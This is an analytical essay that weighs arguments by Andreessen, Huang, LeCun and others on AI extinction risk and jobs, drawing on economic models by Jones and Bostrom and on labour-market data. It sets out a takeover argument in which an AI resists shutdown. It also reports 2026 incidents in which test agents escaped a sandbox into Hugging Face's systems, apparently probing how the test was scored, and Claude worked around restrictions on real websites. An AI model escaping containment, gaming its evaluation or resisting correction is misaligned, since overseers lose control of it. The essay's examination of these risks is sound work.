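Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simpler of the two models that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets out, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as

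δ × *v* ≤ *g*

where *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 worth of goods a year. As people get richer, *v* rises, since they have more to lose.

With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it is worth using AI until *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount (economists call this log utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk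 is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should never start. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up".

His second model treats extinction as a one-time risk taken when society adopts AI. It also allows for AI halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting. A larger γ means extra consumption loses its value faster.

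| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For the two larger values of γ, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much better off money can make anyone. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because, as Jones puts it, deaths averted are "in the same units" as deaths from extinction. This supports Andreessen's decision to base his case on lives, since abundance alone would justify far less risk.

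Jones also finds that caring more about the future does not always favour caution. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk. If AI also halves the death rate, doing so raises it to above 90 per cent. This result is compatible with *Astronomical Waste* because the two papers compare different choices. Jones's society adopts AI now or never, so refusing it leaves every later generation with shorter lives, whereas in Bostrom's argument the benefits still arrive after a delay.

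A law that delays AI is closer to Bostrom's case. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and that it may be best to wait until that research has lowered the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) allows for a pause to improve safety. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause was optimal in certain cases.

### Bostrom on when to launch

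In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the interests of people alive today. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe either. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, not to someone playing Russian roulette.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

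These figures are far above the 0.73 per cent in the break-even rule because they come from comparing developing AI now with never developing it. Someone who waits a year gives up only a year of benefits, so the 97 per cent figure does not apply to that decision.

Bostrom's next model deals with waiting. Let *p*₀ be the risk if launch happens today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate afterwards. The best time to wait is

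*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent of its current level each year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is then zero for a starting risk of 5 per cent, about eight months for 20 per cent, and more than nine years for 50 per cent. If safety work achieves nothing, the best choice is to launch at once even at a risk of 95 per cent.

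Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting by assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years. About 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.76 per cent of the population a year, because most people alive are still far from old age. Putting that rate into his formula lengthens the best delay at a 20 per cent risk from eight months to about eleven years. The best delay would actually be somewhat shorter than that, since today's population will die faster as it ages. At a 5 per cent risk, the formula still favours launching at once, even with the lower death rate.

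In his more elaborate versions, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, unless life after launch is much better than life now. Expecting a much better life after launch shortens the wait. The best date also depends on who is choosing, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from gambling on an early launch than the young and comfortable. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, most people could reasonably wait much longer.

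Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then, in many of his scenarios, pausing for a few months or years before full release. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But even though he counts only people alive today, which is the approach most favourable to Andreessen, he often finds that the best course includes the "deceleration" that Andreessen likens to murder.

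### The number that the Manifesto lacks

Each of these calculations needs an estimate of the risk. Bostrom tries values from 1 to 99 per cent, and Jones shows that raising the risk from 1 to 2 per cent a year can change the answer from 40 years of AI to none. Andreessen gives no estimate in his passage on lives. His claim about "any deceleration" would hold if delay never made anyone safer, but he needs to show that.

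He could defend a narrower claim. A delay cannot reduce the risk of extinction from AI by more than the total risk. If that total is below one in 137, and AI would prevent every death, then reducing extinction risk is not enough to justify a year's delay for people alive today. If AI would prevent a million deaths a year, the total has to be below one in 8,200. Either version requires good evidence for what Andreessen had argued in his earlier essay, that the danger is very small.

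## The claim that catastrophe is science fiction

Many people who think AI poses very little danger say that the feared catastrophe is science fiction. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded the company AMI Labs. He said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that an AI takeover was only science fiction, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, was milder. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he said that the concept of superintelligence was not absurd but was "a science-fiction term".

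Novelists imagined journeys to the Moon long before engineers made one possible, so calling a catastrophe science fiction does not show that it cannot happen. The arguments behind the label deserve more attention and are easier to judge alongside the argument they are meant to refute.

### The argument for danger

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that scepticism about extinction appears mostly in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, and that few scholars have developed it rigorously. They tried to state both sides' reasoning in full. Most are academic philosophers, but Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

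They describe two routes to extinction. One is accident or misuse. Researchers have already shown that an AI system for designing medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons instead. The other route is misalignment, for which the reasoning has five steps:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
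2. Whatever its final goal, a capable system will probably adopt some instrumental goals, which are useful for reaching almost any other goal. Examples are staying in operation and acquiring resources.
3. A system that can improve itself may quickly become far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or shut it down, it resists, because shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal.
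5. A superintelligent system would win that contest.

This version of the argument depends on all five steps, and each is uncertain. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 33 per cent chance, but at 20 per cent each, that would fall to about one in 3,000. A sceptic who doubts each step can therefore arrive at a low probability in good faith. Andreessen denies that software can have goals, LeCun doubts that today's methods lead to superintelligence, and Huang expects engineers to keep their systems under control.

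### Software that wants nothing

In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them for it, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. Because AI is not alive, he reasons, it has no goals and so cannot decide to kill anyone.

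He is right that there is no reason to expect software to hate people or enjoy power, as robots in films do. But the argument for misalignment does not depend on feelings. A chess program is not alive and does not fear losing, yet it defends its queen because a player without one usually loses. Keeping the queen is a goal only in the sense that the program chooses moves that keep it. The second step above requires no other kind of goal. As Swoboda and colleagues explain, self-preservation helps with virtually any task because a system that no longer exists cannot finish one.

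Huang made a similar argument to Andreessen's in September 2026, when Ezra Klein interviewed him for *The New York Times*. He said that AI has no "willpower", only "electrical power" (冷眸, 2026, *黄仁勋最新访谈*). He added that programmers have talked for decades about "spawning" and "killing" computer processes without thinking that the processes were people. But he also described an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, as software that plans its way towards an objective. If the objective is incomplete, he said, the agent will naturally look for the most direct route. That is close to the first step of the argument that AI is dangerous. Huang believes that engineers can solve this problem, but by his own account it can arise in a system that has no will.

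Andreessen assumes that people control AI, but he needs to prove this, since the fear is that they will lose control. Operators can lose control of a nuclear reactor even though it has no motives either.

A more careful version of his argument would treat instrumental goals as a prediction that might be wrong. The chess program does not resist when its user closes the window, because it evaluates only positions on the board. Whether a more general system resists being switched off will depend on how much of the world it models, how far ahead it plans and what its training rewarded. Developers may learn to build capable systems that reliably let people switch them off.

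Andreessen also asked his opponents for a testable hypothesis, and for a way to know "when we are getting into a danger zone". Their theory suggests a test, because it predicts that capable agents will sometimes get round restrictions that block their objectives, even though nobody asked them to. If agents did this less and less as they became much more capable, the theory would lose support.

### What the agents did in 2026

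In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. In October, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

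These events are strong evidence against the claim that software cannot pursue an objective in ways its owners never intended. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. OpenAI had given its agents hacking tasks, so they were already looking for weaknesses. Trying to learn how a test is scored is also very different from trying to survive or gain power, and people did regain control. The incidents therefore support the second step of the argument only slightly, and they are hardly evidence at all about whether a superintelligent system would defeat its makers.

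LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test software, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). That explains how the agents got out but not why they tried to. Huang's diagnosis was more complete. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reported that he saw a failure of containment and a failure of alignment, by which he meant specifying the methods an agent must not use to pursue its goal.

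### Too limited to be dangerous

LeCun's best-known argument is that current AI is not good enough to threaten anyone. In July 2026 he explained why he considers large language models a dead end (Dina (2026), *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). On 1 October *Fortune* published an interview with him headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini (2026)). In Seoul eleven days later he gave his reasons. He said that outside mathematics and software development, today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, that it does not understand the physical world well, and that it is not clever enough to control humanity. He also expects AI to advance gradually in many fields, so in his view a system that could rule over people cannot appear suddenly.

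LeCun's two exceptions matter a great deal because banks, power grids and the laboratories that build AI all depend on software, and the agents at OpenAI had already got into another company's systems. The limits he describes are more reassuring about robots than about hacking, since a model that would be useless in a kitchen could still do serious damage through a computer network.

The evidence supports his main point, that current systems could not take control of humanity. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

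If AI systems are safe only because they are weak, that safety will last only until they become more capable, and AI companies are spending heavily to improve them. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is working on "world models", which are meant to understand their surroundings and predict what will happen next. If he succeeds, AI will no longer have one of the limits on which his reassurance depends.

Huang rates current AI much more highly than LeCun does. *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠* (龙, 2026) reports that an interviewer at the All-In Summit in September asked Huang whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things as well as people, had arrived. Huang said he thought it had, and that AI was already superintelligent in narrow fields such as driving. He and LeCun agree that there is nothing to fear, but LeCun relies partly on the systems being weak, while Huang relies on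 companies managing strong ones well. Their agreement therefore shouldn't be taken as support from two people for the same explanation.

Gradual progress would certainly help by giving people time to notice problems and fix them, but they would still have to use that time. LeCun also said that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Passenger jets are safe largely because regulators certify their designs and investigators study their crashes, so the comparison is a better argument for AI safety rules than against them.

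### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun's second argument would apply even to very capable systems. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. In their view, humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals competing for rank, and engineers need not build it into an intelligent machine.

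This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a clever machine must want to rule, but a system could take control of resources without caring about rank. Farmers have driven many species out of their habitats simply because they wanted the land for crops. Similarly, an AI system might take over computers because they help it finish a task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this pattern on a small scale, since they acted on a poor grasp of how a test was scored rather than a desire for power.

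LeCun's separation of intelligence from motives also weakens another popular reassurance. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, said in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing. But if intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, it presumably doesn't bring kindness either, and a system might understand what people value without acting on it. The hopes that AI won't seek to dominate and that it will care about human values then both depend on designers giving the system the right aims and checking that they succeeded.

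### A history of false alarms

Andreessen argues that the fear of AI is one more moral panic about new technology, relying on Pessimists Archive, a project that documents earlier panics. He also concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a moral panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". Given that concession, the history of such panics cannot show that people are wrong to fear AI. It can at most provide a base rate, by which this alarm is probably false if nearly all earlier ones were.

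The base rate depends on which alarms are counted, and a collection of the pessimists' worst mistakes will contain few cases in which they were right. In the 1920s, public health experts warned against adding lead to petrol, and governments took most of a century to get rid of it. In 1974, chemists warned that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments later phased out the gases and the worst damage never happened, so someone who did not know about the phase-out might think the warning was a false alarm. Even the car, one of Andreessen's own examples, now kills more than a million people a year.

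History is an especially poor guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to record an earlier technology that had killed everyone. People who had survived a series of large risks would see the same record, with no extinctions, as people who had never been in danger. Smaller disasters and near misses are more informative because people survive to study them.

Huang's version of the argument is better because it uses predictions about AI itself. At the All-In Summit he listed several that he said had failed: that AI would replace radiologists within five years, that it would soon write 90 per cent of code, and that OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he told Klein the doomers' "track record is literally horrible". Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI research, did advise people to stop training radiologists,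 and he was wrong. Forecasters who are confident about a date and get it wrong deserve less trust the next time they give one.

But most of Huang's examples concern jobs or the pace of change, and someone who was wrong about radiologists could still be right about weapons. The forecast about code also did better than he suggested, since by Axios' account it came true at Anthropic, though perhaps late. In the interview with Klein, Huang mostly objected to the inference that software engineers would no longer have a job. His list also leaves out predictions that AI would fail at things it later did, such as Marcus' doubts about reasoning puzzles, and a fair record would score both groups on all their forecasts.

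### Ten per cent, zero and the missing evidence

Huang told CBS News in September 2026 that there was no chance of the world ending by 2030. According to a fuller account of his remarks in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026), he also granted that concerns about safety were legitimate. He objected that the industry's dire public warnings had no basis in science, and said companies should work on safety and verification instead of frightening people.

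A few days later Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of societal destruction. Huang replied that it was "not grounded on research" and that a claim is not scientific just because a scientist makes it. He has a point, and Hinton partly agrees, having told CNN in August that such estimates were a "wild guess", because there was too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities.

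If the evidence is too thin to support 10 per cent, however, it is also too thin to support zero. Lacking evidence for a risk is different from having evidence that there is no risk. Which of the two someone has depends on how well anyone has looked. Let *d* be the chance, before anyone looks, that a danger exists, and *s* the chance that a search would find it if it did. Suppose the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the danger exists falls to

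*d* × (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *d* × *s*)

If we start from Hinton's 10 per cent and nobody has looked, *s* is zero and the chance stays at 10 per cent. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 5.3 per cent if it would catch the danger half the time, to about 0.1 per cent if it would catch it 99 times in 100, and to zero only if it would always catch it.

METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also thought the current risk was low, but its review doesn't support the certainty that Huang expressed.

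The same rule protects Huang's side from a bad argument. Andreessen complains that his opponents fall back on "You can't prove it won't happen!" He is right to object, because nobody can prove that most imaginable disasters won't happen. People who warn about AI need a positive reason to start with a *d* high enough to worry about. They can offer the five-step argument, and since July 2026 they can also point to agents that ignored their limits. Whether these reasons justify a *d* of 10 per cent, 1 per cent or much less is a matter of judgement.

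Huang was answering people who had predicted catastrophe by 2030, and his "0%" may have been an emphatic way to say that this is extremely unlikely. But even a correct forecast for 2030 is little guide to the following decades, when laws that governments pass now may still be in force. If the risk were zero until 2030 and then a hypothetical 1 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

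### Safety as engineering

Huang makes a stronger case when he argues that AI safety is ordinary, difficult engineering that people have made sound mysterious. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and 20 per cent into design, whereas most AI laboratories put 80 per cent into capability. He expects the laboratories to reverse that balance. He said "don't ship the product" if it is not ready, and he supports safety audits by outsiders.

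This advice is useful and more demanding than "0%" suggests. But Nvidia's experience may not transfer easily to general-purpose agents. Its engineers can compare a chip with a detailed specification of what it should do, whereas the argument for danger starts from the claim that nobody can write a complete specification for such an agent. More testing will catch many faults, but testers also need to know what to look for.

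Klein objected that OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule about shipping products would not have stopped them. Huang answered that the company should find the cause and fix its process. He added that if a laboratory said it had no way to contain its experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Few advocates of regulation go much further than that. Huang does not say who would decide that a laboratory had reached that point, and he mostly expects companies to judge for themselves when to stop.

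He took a similar view of recursive self-improvement, the process behind the third step of the argument for danger. He said that software has long helped to design computers, which then run better software. He acknowledged that AI is now going through this cycle and that the cycle is getting faster, but he expects companies to test each version before releasing it. Such testing would protect customers, but it would offer less protection against a system that a laboratory uses internally to build the next one.

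### Whether the warnings are a distraction

Huang also called existential fears a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). Critics with very different politics have used the same word. The researcher Timnit Gebru and others argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and treating people unfairly because of biased data. Jordan worries that extinction has become the dominant subject, which he considers very harmful to young people and to the technology's development.

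Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the debate, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. They ask whether each effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, according to the 2024 edition of the AI Index, an annual report on the field. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings caused the increase. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success could have both attracted investors and made people worry about the risks. More money could also pay for work on both present and future problems.

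Experiments can test whether warnings about extinction change what the public cares about. If they do, that would be a reason to talk about extinction less, but it would not change the probability of extinction.

### Scepticism with reasons

Sceptics can doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe without claiming, like LeCun, that the systems are weak or, like Huang, that the risk is zero. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", meaning that it is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for societies to learn from how they handled those. Narayanan defended this view in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October episode of The Ezra Klein Show, two weeks after Huang appeared on the podcast.

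In November, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan developed their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, so new breakthroughs do not undermine their position as they might undermine LeCun's. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this must lead to superintelligence.

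Their argument addresses the last steps of the case for danger, in which greater intelligence turns into control over the world. A brilliant system may not gain much control if it depends on people for money, equipment and authority. This is reasoned scepticism, because observations could count against it. They would have less reason to expect slow change if AI caught up on open-ended tasks, or if companies and governments began handing over important decisions to it within months.

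This argument is weaker for misaligned agents, which may not wait for anyone to adopt them. The agents at OpenAI did not need Hugging Face's permission, and slow-moving institutions can also be slow to defend themselves. Kapoor and his co-authors do have an answer. They want governments to reform institutions, and they call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Better-protected computer networks, for example, would limit the damage from both criminals using AI and agents acting on their own, and governments could start improving them without first agreeing on the probability of extinction.

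## The claim that AI will not cost jobs

Claims about employment are easier to check than claims about extinction, because governments count jobs every month. The optimists' claims about jobs also have more support from established economics. In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen repeated an argument economists have made against fears of machinery since the nineteenth century and concluded that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

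### How cheaper goods create work

Andreessen starts with what economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy. This is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. His own account has four steps:

1. Technology lets companies produce more with less labour.
2. Their lower costs lead to lower prices.
3. Customers spend the money they save on other things.
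4. The new demand creates jobs, some of them in new industries, for the people whom machines replaced.

He also expects wages to rise, because workers who produce more are worth more, and an employer who refuses to pay them more will lose them to a rival. As evidence, he cites two recent scares about job losses, over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s. He writes that by late 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before.

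He also considers what would happen if AI could do all existing work. Prices would fall almost to zero, people could afford far more, and entrepreneurs would hire both people and AI to meet the new demand. If AI then took those jobs too, "the cycle would repeat". According to Fortune (2025), he predicted in October 2025 that in such a world things that once cost $100 would sell for a penny.

### Huang on shortages and frightened students

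Huang is more concerned with how the warnings affect people choosing a career. In an interview with Schmidt's think tank, he said that it would be "hurtful" to talk graduates out of software engineering if the United States turned out to need more engineers than ever. He called it "ridiculous" to scare people with the idea that AI would eliminate half of entry-level jobs. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reported the interview on 2 May.

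Huang gave two reasons for expecting demand for software engineers to grow. The first is that a job's purpose is different from its tasks. Engineers write code to solve problems, he argued, and that purpose remains when AI writes the code. The second is that the amount of code the world needs is not fixed. If the world now writes a billion lines a day, he said, it needs a trillion. Ma added that demand for software engineers was rising, according to the hiring site Indeed.

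Huang is right that a false alarm could cause a shortage of workers, since a student who avoids a subject in 2026 will not be available to employers in 2030. But false reassurance also harms students by leading them to pay for training in work that is disappearing. Which mistake is worse depends on which forecast is right, so the danger of scaring people is not evidence for or against either forecast.

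Huang also estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in a few years. That would be about 0.3 per cent of US employment, and it does not subtract any jobs that AI eliminated or that employers decided not to create.

He has also argued that AI, and robots in particular, will do work for which employers cannot find people. The shortage is real, but it is mostly in different kinds of work from the job losses. Levanon (2026), an economist at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, listed both a lack of blue-collar workers in the United States and high unemployment among young graduates, and wrote that AI was "starting to eliminate office jobs". Bricklaying robots would ease the shortage, but more graduates are looking for work because chatbots can draft reports.

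### Amodei's forecast

On 28 May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. He accused companies and governments of "sugar-coating" what was coming. He thought it very possible that cancer would be cured and the economy would grow by 10 per cent a year while a fifth of people had no job. A boom of the kind Andreessen predicts would therefore be consistent with Amodei's forecast.

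So far unemployment has hardly moved. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, pointed out in July 2026 that the US rate had been 4.2 per cent in June, and that unemployment had not risen more in the jobs most exposed to AI than in others. 中财网's *Anthropic经济主管反驳CEO* (2026) reports that he expects no clear effect on overall unemployment for at least another year. He argues that AI's abilities are uneven, so every job still needs people to handle the difficult parts and correct mistakes. He is less certain about what will happen if AI begins to improve itself.

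Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so these figures are evidence against a fast version of it but do not refute it. He has since become less specific. In May, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him as changing the narrative. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss". This forecast will be harder to test because it gives no date or rate. In September, Anthropic published three scenarios for the US job market, which *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) presented.

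### When a more productive trade hires more people

Andreessen is right that it is a fallacy to assume the amount of work is fixed, and two centuries of machinery have not produced permanent mass unemployment. This means that work does not have to shrink, but it does not prove that work will grow. Within a single occupation, the amount of work can grow or shrink.

Suppose that AI makes each worker in a trade more productive by a fraction *g*, that labour is the only cost, and that employers pass on the whole saving to customers. Let *e* measure how strongly customers respond to price, so that if *e* is 1, a price cut of 1 per cent raises sales by about 1 per cent. Then

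jobs after ÷ jobs before = (1 + *g*)^(*e* − 1)

A 2025 study cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) found that AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15 per cent more issues an hour. With *g* at 0.15, the number of jobs falls by about 7 per cent if *e* is 0.5, and rises by about 7 per cent if *e* is 1.5. When greater efficiency raises total use of a resource, economists call it the Jevons paradox. Better steam engines, for example, led Britain to burn more coal. Huang's trillion lines of code amount to a claim that *e* is well above 1 for software. That is plausible, because many problems could use software that nobody can currently afford to write. Such a high value is less plausible for complaints about phone bills, since few people will complain more because calls have become cheaper to answer.

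Even where *e* is low, Andreessen can reply that customers spend the money they save on something else, which creates work in another trade. That has usually happened, but the new work may be in another city and may require qualifications that the person who answered the phone does not have.

### What people could still charge

The assumption most likely to fail is that people will keep an advantage in some kind of work that pays enough to live on. Earlier machines replaced muscles or particular mental skills, and workers moved to tasks the machines could not do. Amodei expects AI to substitute for human thinking much more generally, and faster. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Fortune (2026) quoted among critics of a16z's position, says that if the quest for artificial general intelligence succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy".

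Optimists have a good answer in the theory of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, computing power is limited, and its owners will use it where it earns most. That leaves the other work to people. What the theory does not guarantee is their pay, because no employer will give a person more than it would cost to have AI do the same work:

highest hourly wage = cost of an hour of computing ÷ hours of human work it replaces

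Suppose that an hour of computing replaces ten hours of bookkeeping. If computing is so scarce that drug designers will pay $1,000 for that hour, a bookkeeper can charge up to $100 an hour. If companies build enough data centres to bring the price down to $20, the bookkeeper can charge at most $2. Everyone who wants a job might still have one, as Andreessen predicts, but wages would be too low to cover rent.

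Two dollars would go a long way if everything else became equally cheap. Software and legal advice might, but AI will not make land cheap, and Andreessen himself names housing, education and health care as sectors that resist new technology. He also expects consumers to have enormous spending power in a world where AI does everything, but most people get theirs from wages. If that income goes to the owners of AI instead, low prices will not help people who have no income. His reply to the worry about inequality is that sellers want the largest possible market, which explains why many people will be able to use AI but not how they will earn money.

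None of this has happened yet. McCrory's description of AI's uneven abilities implies that people still have plenty of work in which AI cannot replace them. Whether that continues depends on AI's future capabilities, which cannot be inferred from the history of looms and steam engines.

### The missing office jobs

The strongest sign of trouble by late 2026 is in American white-collar employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but had never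 been hired. RAISE US has partners on both sides of the argument over jobs, including Anthropic and Microsoft (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

The measure McCrory used can miss weak hiring. US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one is not counted in any occupation's unemployment rate. McCrory accepts that young people entering jobs exposed to AI are under pressure, but considers this a normal adjustment.

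But the 1.5 million is the difference between a count and an uncertain projection. If projected growth since 2019 were 0.3 percentage points a year lower, the gap would shrink by more than 600,000. Levanon notes that the working-age population has stopped growing, which is some reason to expect slower growth. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring as possible causes. The timing also points to causes other than AI. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) dates the job losses in finance, information and professional services to late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and few companies could have reorganised around it.

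Comparisons between industries are more informative than a single trend. Irwin and Brown report that entry-level job advertisements in industries with widespread AI use were 3 to 8 per cent below their recent average in the year to June 2026, and almost unchanged across the wider economy. A Stanford study of payroll data, described in The Straits Times, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations lagged behind that of their peers, largely because of weaker hiring. The study presents this result as descriptive, not causal. The industries that use AI most may also be the ones that overhired in 2021.

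Some evidence favours the optimists. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 per cent said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 per cent said they had reduced it. These figures count employers rather than jobs, so cuts at a few very large companies could outweigh extra hiring at many small ones. A June assessment by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment.

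### Call centres and the Philippines

Chatbots compete more directly with call-centre workers than with almost anyone else. Altman said that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) contrasts that prediction with continued growth in the Philippines.

Call centre employment is shrinking slowly worldwide. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts it 5.3 per cent below its peak of December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in both grew together until ChatGPT's launch, after which it stalled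 or declined in call centres and kept growing in the other work. A general economic slowdown would not explain that difference, but causes other than AI that affect only call centres might, such as better self-service websites or clients cutting costs.

In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million, according to the industry's association. These figures can both be right because they cover different places and define the industry differently. Companies may also be moving work from expensive countries to cheaper ones while the total falls, and AI could be helping them do it. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. AI could therefore eliminate some jobs in the United States while creating others in the Philippines.

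Philippine hiring might have been faster without AI, so the growth does not show that AI is harmless. A fall would not have shown that AI was to blame either, because proposals in Washington to keep call centres in America may also discourage clients from expanding in the Philippines. National and industry totals cannot isolate AI's effect. To do that, researchers would need to compare employers that are alike except in their use of AI, and then check whether any jobs lost at one had reappeared at another.

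### More jobs, but for whom?

Total US employment has risen by about 3.7 million since April 2023, but office jobs have become harder for graduates to find. Andreessen conflates the number of jobs with who gets them when he writes that new demand creates jobs "for the people who were replaced by machines". His economics supports the growth in demand, but it does not show that the same people get the new jobs. In early nineteenth-century Britain, textile factories took on many new workers while the pay of handloom weavers collapsed.

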